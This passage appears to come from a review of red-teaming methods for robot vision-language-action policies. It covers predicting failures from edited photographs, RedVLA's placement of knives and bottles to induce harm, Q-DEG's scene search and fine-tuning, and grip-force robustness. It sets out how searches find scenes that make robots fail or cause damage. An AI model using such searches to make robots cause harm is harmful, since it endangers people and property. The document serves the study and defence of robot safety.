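Benchmarks also test policies in altered scenes, but they use the same list of changes for every policy. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs under 22 kinds of change in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks with household objects. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%, and the weak points differed from model to model. Even a mild version of a distracting instruction left two models with almost no successes, while the other five kept 60–73% of theirs. A search aimed at one policy can concentrate on that policy's weak points.

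### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Testing a real robot in many different conditions is slow and expensive. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which conditions would make a policy fail, without running the robot in them. Their work, at Google DeepMind, used two policies that had learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations. An operator picked the target by marking a point in the camera image instead of naming it, so neither policy was a VLA. Each succeeded in about 65% of tries under ordinary conditions.

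The prediction takes three steps:

1. An image-editing model alters photographs from the start of ordinary runs, following a written request such as to add a person near the table or to turn the table blue. It makes four versions, and a model of images and text picks the best one or rejects them all.
2. The policy's network processes each edited photograph. A program takes the numbers inside the network, called an embedding, and measures how far they lie from the embeddings of the most similar ordinary photographs.
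3. If the distance is above a threshold, the program flags the photograph as an anomaly. The predicted success rate is 1 minus the share of photographs flagged.

The researchers set the threshold so that the formula gives the policy's actual success rate under ordinary conditions. For a policy that succeeds 65% of the time, the program flags 35 of 100 ordinary photographs. If it then flags 90 of 100 photographs edited to show a different table height, the predicted success rate at that height is 10%.

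People are not good at guessing how changes to a robot's surroundings will affect its policy. Changing the height of the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 real tries, with at least 20 for each policy in each of twelve conditions. On average, the predicted success rate was off by 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. They considered both errors roughly within the noise of 20 tries, which is reasonable for 10 points but generous for 19. When the true success rate is near 50%, the rate measured over 20 tries is off by about 9 points on average, and by less when the true rate is closer to 0 or 100%. The method also ranked the conditions from most to least harmful fairly well, with rank correlations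 of 0.8 and 0.7 (1 is a perfect match).

The editing does not seem to be the main source of error. When the researchers used real photographs of the altered conditions, the predictions were off by 20 and 21 points, no better than with edited ones. But they had only about 20 real photographs for each condition, compared with 100 edited ones.

They then collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance (blue light, a different table height and a blue table). After fine-tuning on the old and new data, one policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions. It also succeeded two to five times as often under other colours of light and table, for which it had no new data, and did better under ordinary conditions. They didn't fine-tune another copy on the same number of demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions,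 so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using the predictions to choose conditions.

The method can find only weaknesses that are visible in a photograph taken before the robot moves. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an object whose weight changes while its appearance stays the same, and suggest using simulation for such cases. Friction is often just as hard to see, and so is how firmly a gripper will hold an object when somebody pulls on it.

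### Knives and bottles in the robot's path

A robot can also cause damage while completing its task. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) searched for such cases by adding one object, such as a knife or a wine bottle, to an ordinary LIBERO scene and leaving the instruction and everything else unchanged.

Programs in the simulator check for three kinds of harm. The first is a single event, such as picking up a knife or knocking over a bottle. The second builds up over time, such as striking the table more than three times or pressing on a drawer with more than 100 newtons of force. The third depends on the order of events, such as putting a book on a stove that the robot has already turned on.

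The search begins by running the policy in the ordinary scene to record where the gripper travels, where it closes and where it moves back and forth. The researchers choose a harm and a suitable object, and put the object in one of these places. They use another VLA to check that the harm can occur, and they check that the task is still possible. The policy then runs in the new scene. If nothing harmful happens, the program moves the object 1 cm towards the nearest point on the gripper's path, or towards the nearest point where the gripper closed if the aim is to make it grasp the object. It then tries again, up to ten times. The search uses only the robot's movements and requires no access to the policy's network.

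The table shows how often the search produced the intended harm. The figures for each kind are averages over three or four groups of scenes in the paper's results.

| Kind of harm | OpenVLA | π0.5 | Average of six VLAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single event | 95% | 97% | 95% |
| Build-up over time | 86% | 97% | 94% |
| Order of events | 26% | 94% | 77% |
| All groups of scenes | 65% | 96% | 88% |

The paper's text gives averages for the six models of 88.9% for harms that build up and 66.1% for harms that depend on order, both lower than those in its results table.

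π0.5, a later version of π0, did the most harm, and OpenVLA, an older and weaker model, did the least. OpenVLA's advantage comes mostly from harms that depend on order, probably because it often fails before it gets to the dangerous step. A robot that can't turn on the stove won't set a book on fire. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of the same model, completed 97% of ordinary tasks instead of 77%, and its rate of harm rose from 65% to 90%. A low rate of harm can therefore simply mean that the robot is not very capable.

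The 96% for π0.5 also reflects up to ten runs rather than one, because the search has up to ten chances to move the object and stops as soon as the harm occurs. Even if moving the object made no difference, a harm that happened in 26% of runs would happen at least once in ten runs 95% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues ran each model once on each scene the search had found for it, the harm occurred in 46 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. For π0.5 it was 59%, compared with 57% for scenes in which the researchers had placed the object but the search had not yet moved it, so most of the danger for this model came from the initial placement.

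Those rates are still high, and the problem also occurs on a real arm. There, π0 and π0.5 completed three tasks, such as putting a cup on a bowl, in more than 90% of tries. The researchers then laid a knife on the target object or stood cups in the arm's path. The robot grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of tries, with ten tries for each task.

The defence is a small network that reads π0's internal activity at each step and estimates the risk of harm. The network stops the robot if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

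| | Tasks used to train the guard | Two other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without the guard | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Harm with the guard | 31.4% | 46.7% |
| Loss of success in ordinary scenes | 4.1 points | 10.0 points |

The guard prevents more than half of the harm, but it sometimes stops the robot when nothing is wrong, especially in tasks it was not trained on. The guard doesn't change the policy, so the robot never learns to move the knife aside or reach around the bottle. In the 2016 grasping experiment, by contrast, the adversary's successes changed how the robot grasped.

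### Twenty-five numbers that describe a scene

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) presents Q-DEG, a method that also retrains the policy. Stefanos Nikolaidis co-authored both this paper and the 2019 study with human adversaries. Quality diversity methods search for many good solutions that differ from one another, instead of a single best one. Here a good solution is a scene in which the policy often fails.

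Twenty-five numbers describe each scene. Six set the camera's position and angle, three set the lamp's position, three set the table's colour, three set the colour of reflections, and ten set the positions of the objects on the table. The task is always to pick up a bowl and put it on a plate, and the instruction identifies the bowl by where it stands. If a new scene makes the instruction false, a program moves the objects by the smallest amount that makes it true.

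The policy attempts each scene four times. The scene's score is the share of attempts that fail, but a scene scores zero if all four fail. This keeps the search from filling up with impossible scenes, the problem that Huang, Xu and colleagues had with the car that learned to block the lane. Huang, Xu and colleagues trained a separate policy to estimate what was possible, whereas Zhao and colleagues treat a scene as possible if the policy succeeds at least once.

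The rule also determines how hard the scenes will be. If the policy succeeds in a scene with probability p, the scene's expected score is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁴

The first term is the expected share of failures, and the second removes the cases in which all four attempts fail. The score is highest, at 0.47, when the chance of success, p, is about 37%. A scene with an 80% chance of success scores 0.20 on average. One with a 10% chance scores 0.24, because all four attempts fail about two times out of three. The search favours scenes of medium difficulty and tends to miss possible scenes in which the policy almost never succeeds. The policy may have the most to learn from those scenes.

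### Keeping the failures different

A search that only maximised failure could find one bad camera angle and return hundreds of versions of it. To prevent this, Q-DEG compares scenes by how the policy's network responds to them. It takes the activity of the last layer before the network chooses an action, averages it over the four attempts, and reduces the thousands of values to two. These determine the scene's cell in a 100-by-100 grid. Scenes in the same cell produce similar initial activity in the network, even if they look different to a person. The two values capture only about half of the variation in the network's activity, so some scenes in the same cell may still differ in ways that matter.

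New scenes come from an algorithm called CMA-ES. It draws eight sets of 25 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the sets that earned the most. A scene earns its score minus a threshold t for its cell, and afterwards the threshold rises:

new t = 0.9 × t + 0.1 × (the scene's score or t, whichever is larger)

Every threshold starts at zero, so if the first scene in a cell scores 0.75, its reward is 0.75. The threshold then rises to 0.075, and a second scene with the same score gets 0.675. After ten such scenes the threshold is 0.49, and the next gets only 0.26. The search can then get a larger reward by finding failures in other cells. If the program had to repair a scene, it also reduces the reward according to the size of the repair. When the search gets stuck, it restarts from the hardest scene in a cell it has already filled.

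Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with two simpler searches. One drew scenes at random from close to the default, and the other used CMA-ES to maximise failures without the grid. Each search had 3,200 rollouts (complete runs of the policy), enough for 800 scenes. All three found hundreds of scenes where the policy sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded, and those from Q-DEG looked the most varied. The search that only maximised failures found about as many of these scenes as Q-DEG on two of the models, but Q-DEG found more on π0.5, the hardest model to make fail.

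Drawing scenes at random from the whole permitted range produced only about 180 usable scenes for π0.5, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST, because most scenes were so unusual that the models failed every time.

### Learning from its own successes

For fine-tuning, the researchers keep the shortest successful rollout from each scene in which the policy sometimes failed. They add a tenth of the original training data, so that the model can still do the default tasks, and train the model to copy these movements, so no person has to demonstrate anything. They don't use the failed rollouts, although Zhao and colleagues note that these contain information about what to avoid.

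They held out a fifth of each search's scenes for testing. In the table, "other hard scenes" is the average for the held-out scenes from the two simpler searches.

| Model and test | Before | Random scenes | Failures only | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, default tasks | 98.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| π0.5, Q-DEG's hard scenes | 38.0% | 61.8% | 70.5% | 81.8% |
| π0.5, other hard scenes | 66.2% | 63.7% | 76.3% | 73.0% |
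| OpenVLA-OFT, default tasks | 96.2% | 94.8% | 86.7% | 93.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Q-DEG's hard scenes | 47.2% | 50.8% | 55.6% | 69.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, other hard scenes | 51.0% | 67.4% | 58.5% | 77.0% |
| π0-FAST, default tasks | 96.8% | 68.6% | 82.6% | 89.6% |
| π0-FAST, Q-DEG's hard scenes | 54.8% | 51.3% | 36.9% | 56.1% |
| π0-FAST, other hard scenes | 28.5% | 38.9% | 31.3% | 39.3% |

Training with Q-DEG raised π0.5's success rate on Q-DEG's own hard scenes from 38.0% to 81.8%. The gain was much smaller on scenes from the other searches, where fine-tuning on failures alone did slightly better. The OpenVLA-OFT results are the best evidence that variety helps, because Q-DEG's training raised that model's success rate by 22 points on Q-DEG's scenes and by 26 on the others. π0-FAST improved by only 1.3 points on Q-DEG's scenes, from 54.8% to 56.1%, but by 11 on the others.

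The results table doesn't show how much these figures would vary across repeated fine-tuning runs. The researchers also didn't run a new search against the fine-tuned models. As with the four-legged robot of 2024, success on previously found failures doesn't reliably show how easily a search could find new ones.

For the real-robot test, the researchers trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations of each of two tasks, reaching for a bowl in the middle of the table and for one next to a plate. They then ran each search with 832 simulated rollouts and fine-tuned a copy of the model on the successes. The copy without red-teaming received the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations, a control that many earlier experiments lacked. Each copy made 20 tries per task on a real arm.

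The copy trained with Q-DEG reached the correct bowl more consistently than the others, which often kept going to the same wrong spot. A try counted as a success once the gripper was around the rim of the correct bowl. The robot didn't have to lift the bowl, so the test measured its ability to find the object, not to hold it.

### The cost to ordinary performance

Every fine-tuned model in the table did worse on the default tasks than it had before fine-tuning. Each figure comes from 500 tries, so it is fairly precise. After Q-DEG's training, failures rose from 8 to 22 for π0.5, from 19 to 31 for OpenVLA-OFT and from 16 to 52 for π0-FAST. The increase for OpenVLA-OFT could be due to chance, but the other two are very unlikely to be.

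Q-DEG's training raises a robot's overall success only if the robot meets hard scenes often enough to make up for the losses on default tasks. Averaged over all three sets of hard scenes, the training raised success by 19 points for π0.5, 25 for OpenVLA-OFT and 8 for π0-FAST. To offset the losses, at least 13% of scenes must be hard for π0.5, 9% for OpenVLA-OFT and about half for π0-FAST. A robot in a home, where the light and the furniture keep changing, might well pass the two lower thresholds, while one at a fixed station in a factory might not.

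Lechner and colleagues argued in 2021 that adversarial training harms a robot's performance more than it helps. For two of the three models here, the gain on hard scenes was far larger than the loss on default ones. The difficulty of the training scenes also doesn't seem to be the main cause of the loss, since training on random scenes close to the default did the most damage to π0.5 and π0-FAST, cutting π0-FAST's success on default tasks from 96.8% to 68.6%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss to forgetting caused by the extra training on hard scenes. They could have tested how much of it the hard scenes caused by fine-tuning another copy of the model on its own successes in the default scenes.

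A loss is not inevitable, since the policy of Majumdar and colleagues improved under ordinary conditions after training in its three weak spots. But it started at only 65%, so it had much more room to improve, and its new data came from fresh demonstrations on the real robot rather than its own rollouts. Old demonstrations also made up 80% of each fine-tuning batch.

### What the researchers cite

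None of the three main papers cites the 2016 experiment with the snatching arm or the 2019 experiment with people. The omission is more notable for Q-DEG, because Nikolaidis worked on both that paper and the 2019 study.

Majumdar and colleagues trace red-teaming from the military, where one team plays the enemy to find flaws in a plan, to language models, where people and later programs searched for prompts that produce harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues also start from the red-teaming of language models, but argue that a robot's danger comes more from its physical surroundings than from harmful requests, so methods that only rewrite prompts will miss it. They compare their work with attacks that alter a VLA's instructions, camera images or sensors.

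Q-DEG builds mainly on two earlier lines of work. One is scenario generation, in which Nikolaidis and others had used quality diversity since 2021 to find situations where robots and people work badly together. The other is *Rainbow Teaming*, a 2024 method that uses the same kind of search to find varied prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. Nikolaidis's group had already adapted that idea to the instructions given to VLAs. Zhao and colleagues also cite Majumdar and colleagues' edited photographs and Goel and colleagues' altered shapes.

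The one link to the older work on robots is in *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It cites the 2017 paper by Pinto and colleagues, in which an adversary pushed simulated walkers, as an early example of training for changes in a robot's surroundings. Missing citations don't rule out influence, especially where the same person worked on both, but they show that the researchers presented their methods as descendants of other work.

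### Forces on a held object

None of these searches involves pulling on an object while the robot is holding it. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have trained a generalist policy against an opponent that pulls on held objects, although several papers have come close.

In *Knocked Off Course* (2026), Guo and colleagues tested vision-language-action models (VLAs) under 17 kinds of disturbance, including an outside force applied for a few steps at random intervals. Errors in the robot's own movements reduced performance the most. π0's success rate fell to 52% when the noise in its movements was 2.5% of the largest allowed value, and to zero at 5%.

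The adversary in their remedy is only a calculation on recorded data. For each recorded action, a program finds the small change that would most increase the model's training error, and the model then trains on both the original and the altered action. Together with training on altered images and instructions, this raised π0's average success under the 17 disturbances by 12.6 points. A separate method, also called *RobustVLA* (2025), uses reinforcement learning to make VLAs less sensitive to noise in their images and movements.

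Guo and colleagues also point out that the older games are hard to repeat with VLAs because an adversary needs a robot or a simulator that responds to its moves, and VLAs usually learn from a fixed set of recordings. A recording can't show whether a grasp would have held against a harder pull. This obstacle is shrinking as more researchers train VLAs by reinforcement learning in simulation.

*FoRe* (Peng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used such training for a more basic problem. VLAs often miss an object and carry on to the destination with an empty gripper. *FoRe* added a force sensor to detect this and a separate policy to try again. That policy received a reward of 1 if the object stayed in the gripper during a lift and 0 otherwise. On real robots, success rose by 25 points with one VLA and 22 with another. The reward is the same kind of lift test that Pinto and Gupta used in 2015, so it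 doesn't favour a firm grip over one just strong enough to lift the object.

*VTLA-RL* (Wu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest to training for a firm hold. The researchers gave π0.5 touch sensors in both fingers and let it control its grip force. The policy first copied demonstrations of moving a drink can and a milk carton into a basket, all with the same weight in each container. It then practised in simulation, initially with varying object positions and later with varying weight and friction as well. It earned a reward only for completing the task.

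The real-robot test used weights hidden inside the containers and a slippery film over the sensors, because otherwise the objects rarely slipped. Each figure comes from 20 tries.

| Policy | Can 150 g, carton 100 g | Can 550 g, carton 500 g | Can 700 g, carton 650 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| With practice in simulation | 100% | 95% | 70% |
| With practice but no sense of touch | 90% | 50% | 25% |

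Practice raised the number of successes from 33 to 53 out of 60. The gain was about as large with light containers as with heavy ones, so much of it probably came from better general handling rather than a better response to weight. Touch mattered more as weight increased. Without it, the policy was 10 points worse with the lightest containers and 45 points worse with the heaviest.

In simulation, the robot's average grip force on the can rose by less than 3% after practice, and on the carton it stayed the same, so the robot didn't succeed by squeezing harder. Wu and colleagues suspect that it learned to apply force in a way that suited each shape. In one real-world run, when the container began to slip, the robot opened its gripper, shifted position and took hold again.

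A hidden weight pulls on a grip in only one direction and doesn't move to where the grip is weakest. The random weights and friction in this training are more like the random variation that Zhang, Wu and colleagues used with a four-fingered hand in 2025 than like an arm trying to snatch the object away.

A robot trained only to resist an adversary's pull could also learn to crush objects. *ManiPhysicsBench* (2026) tests whether VLAs damage what they handle. In many runs, the robot moved the object successfully but squeezed it hard enough to damage it. Adversarial training for a generalist policy would need to limit the robot's grip force as well as the adversary's pull, at least for fragile objects such as tomatoes.

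Outside generalist policies, training sometimes includes forces on the object itself. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration* (2026), researchers taught robot hands from recordings of people and applied forces and torques to parts of the object during practice. They drew these at random from those that people's hands had exerted in the recordings. The disturbances therefore suited the task, but no opponent chose them to break the robot's grip.
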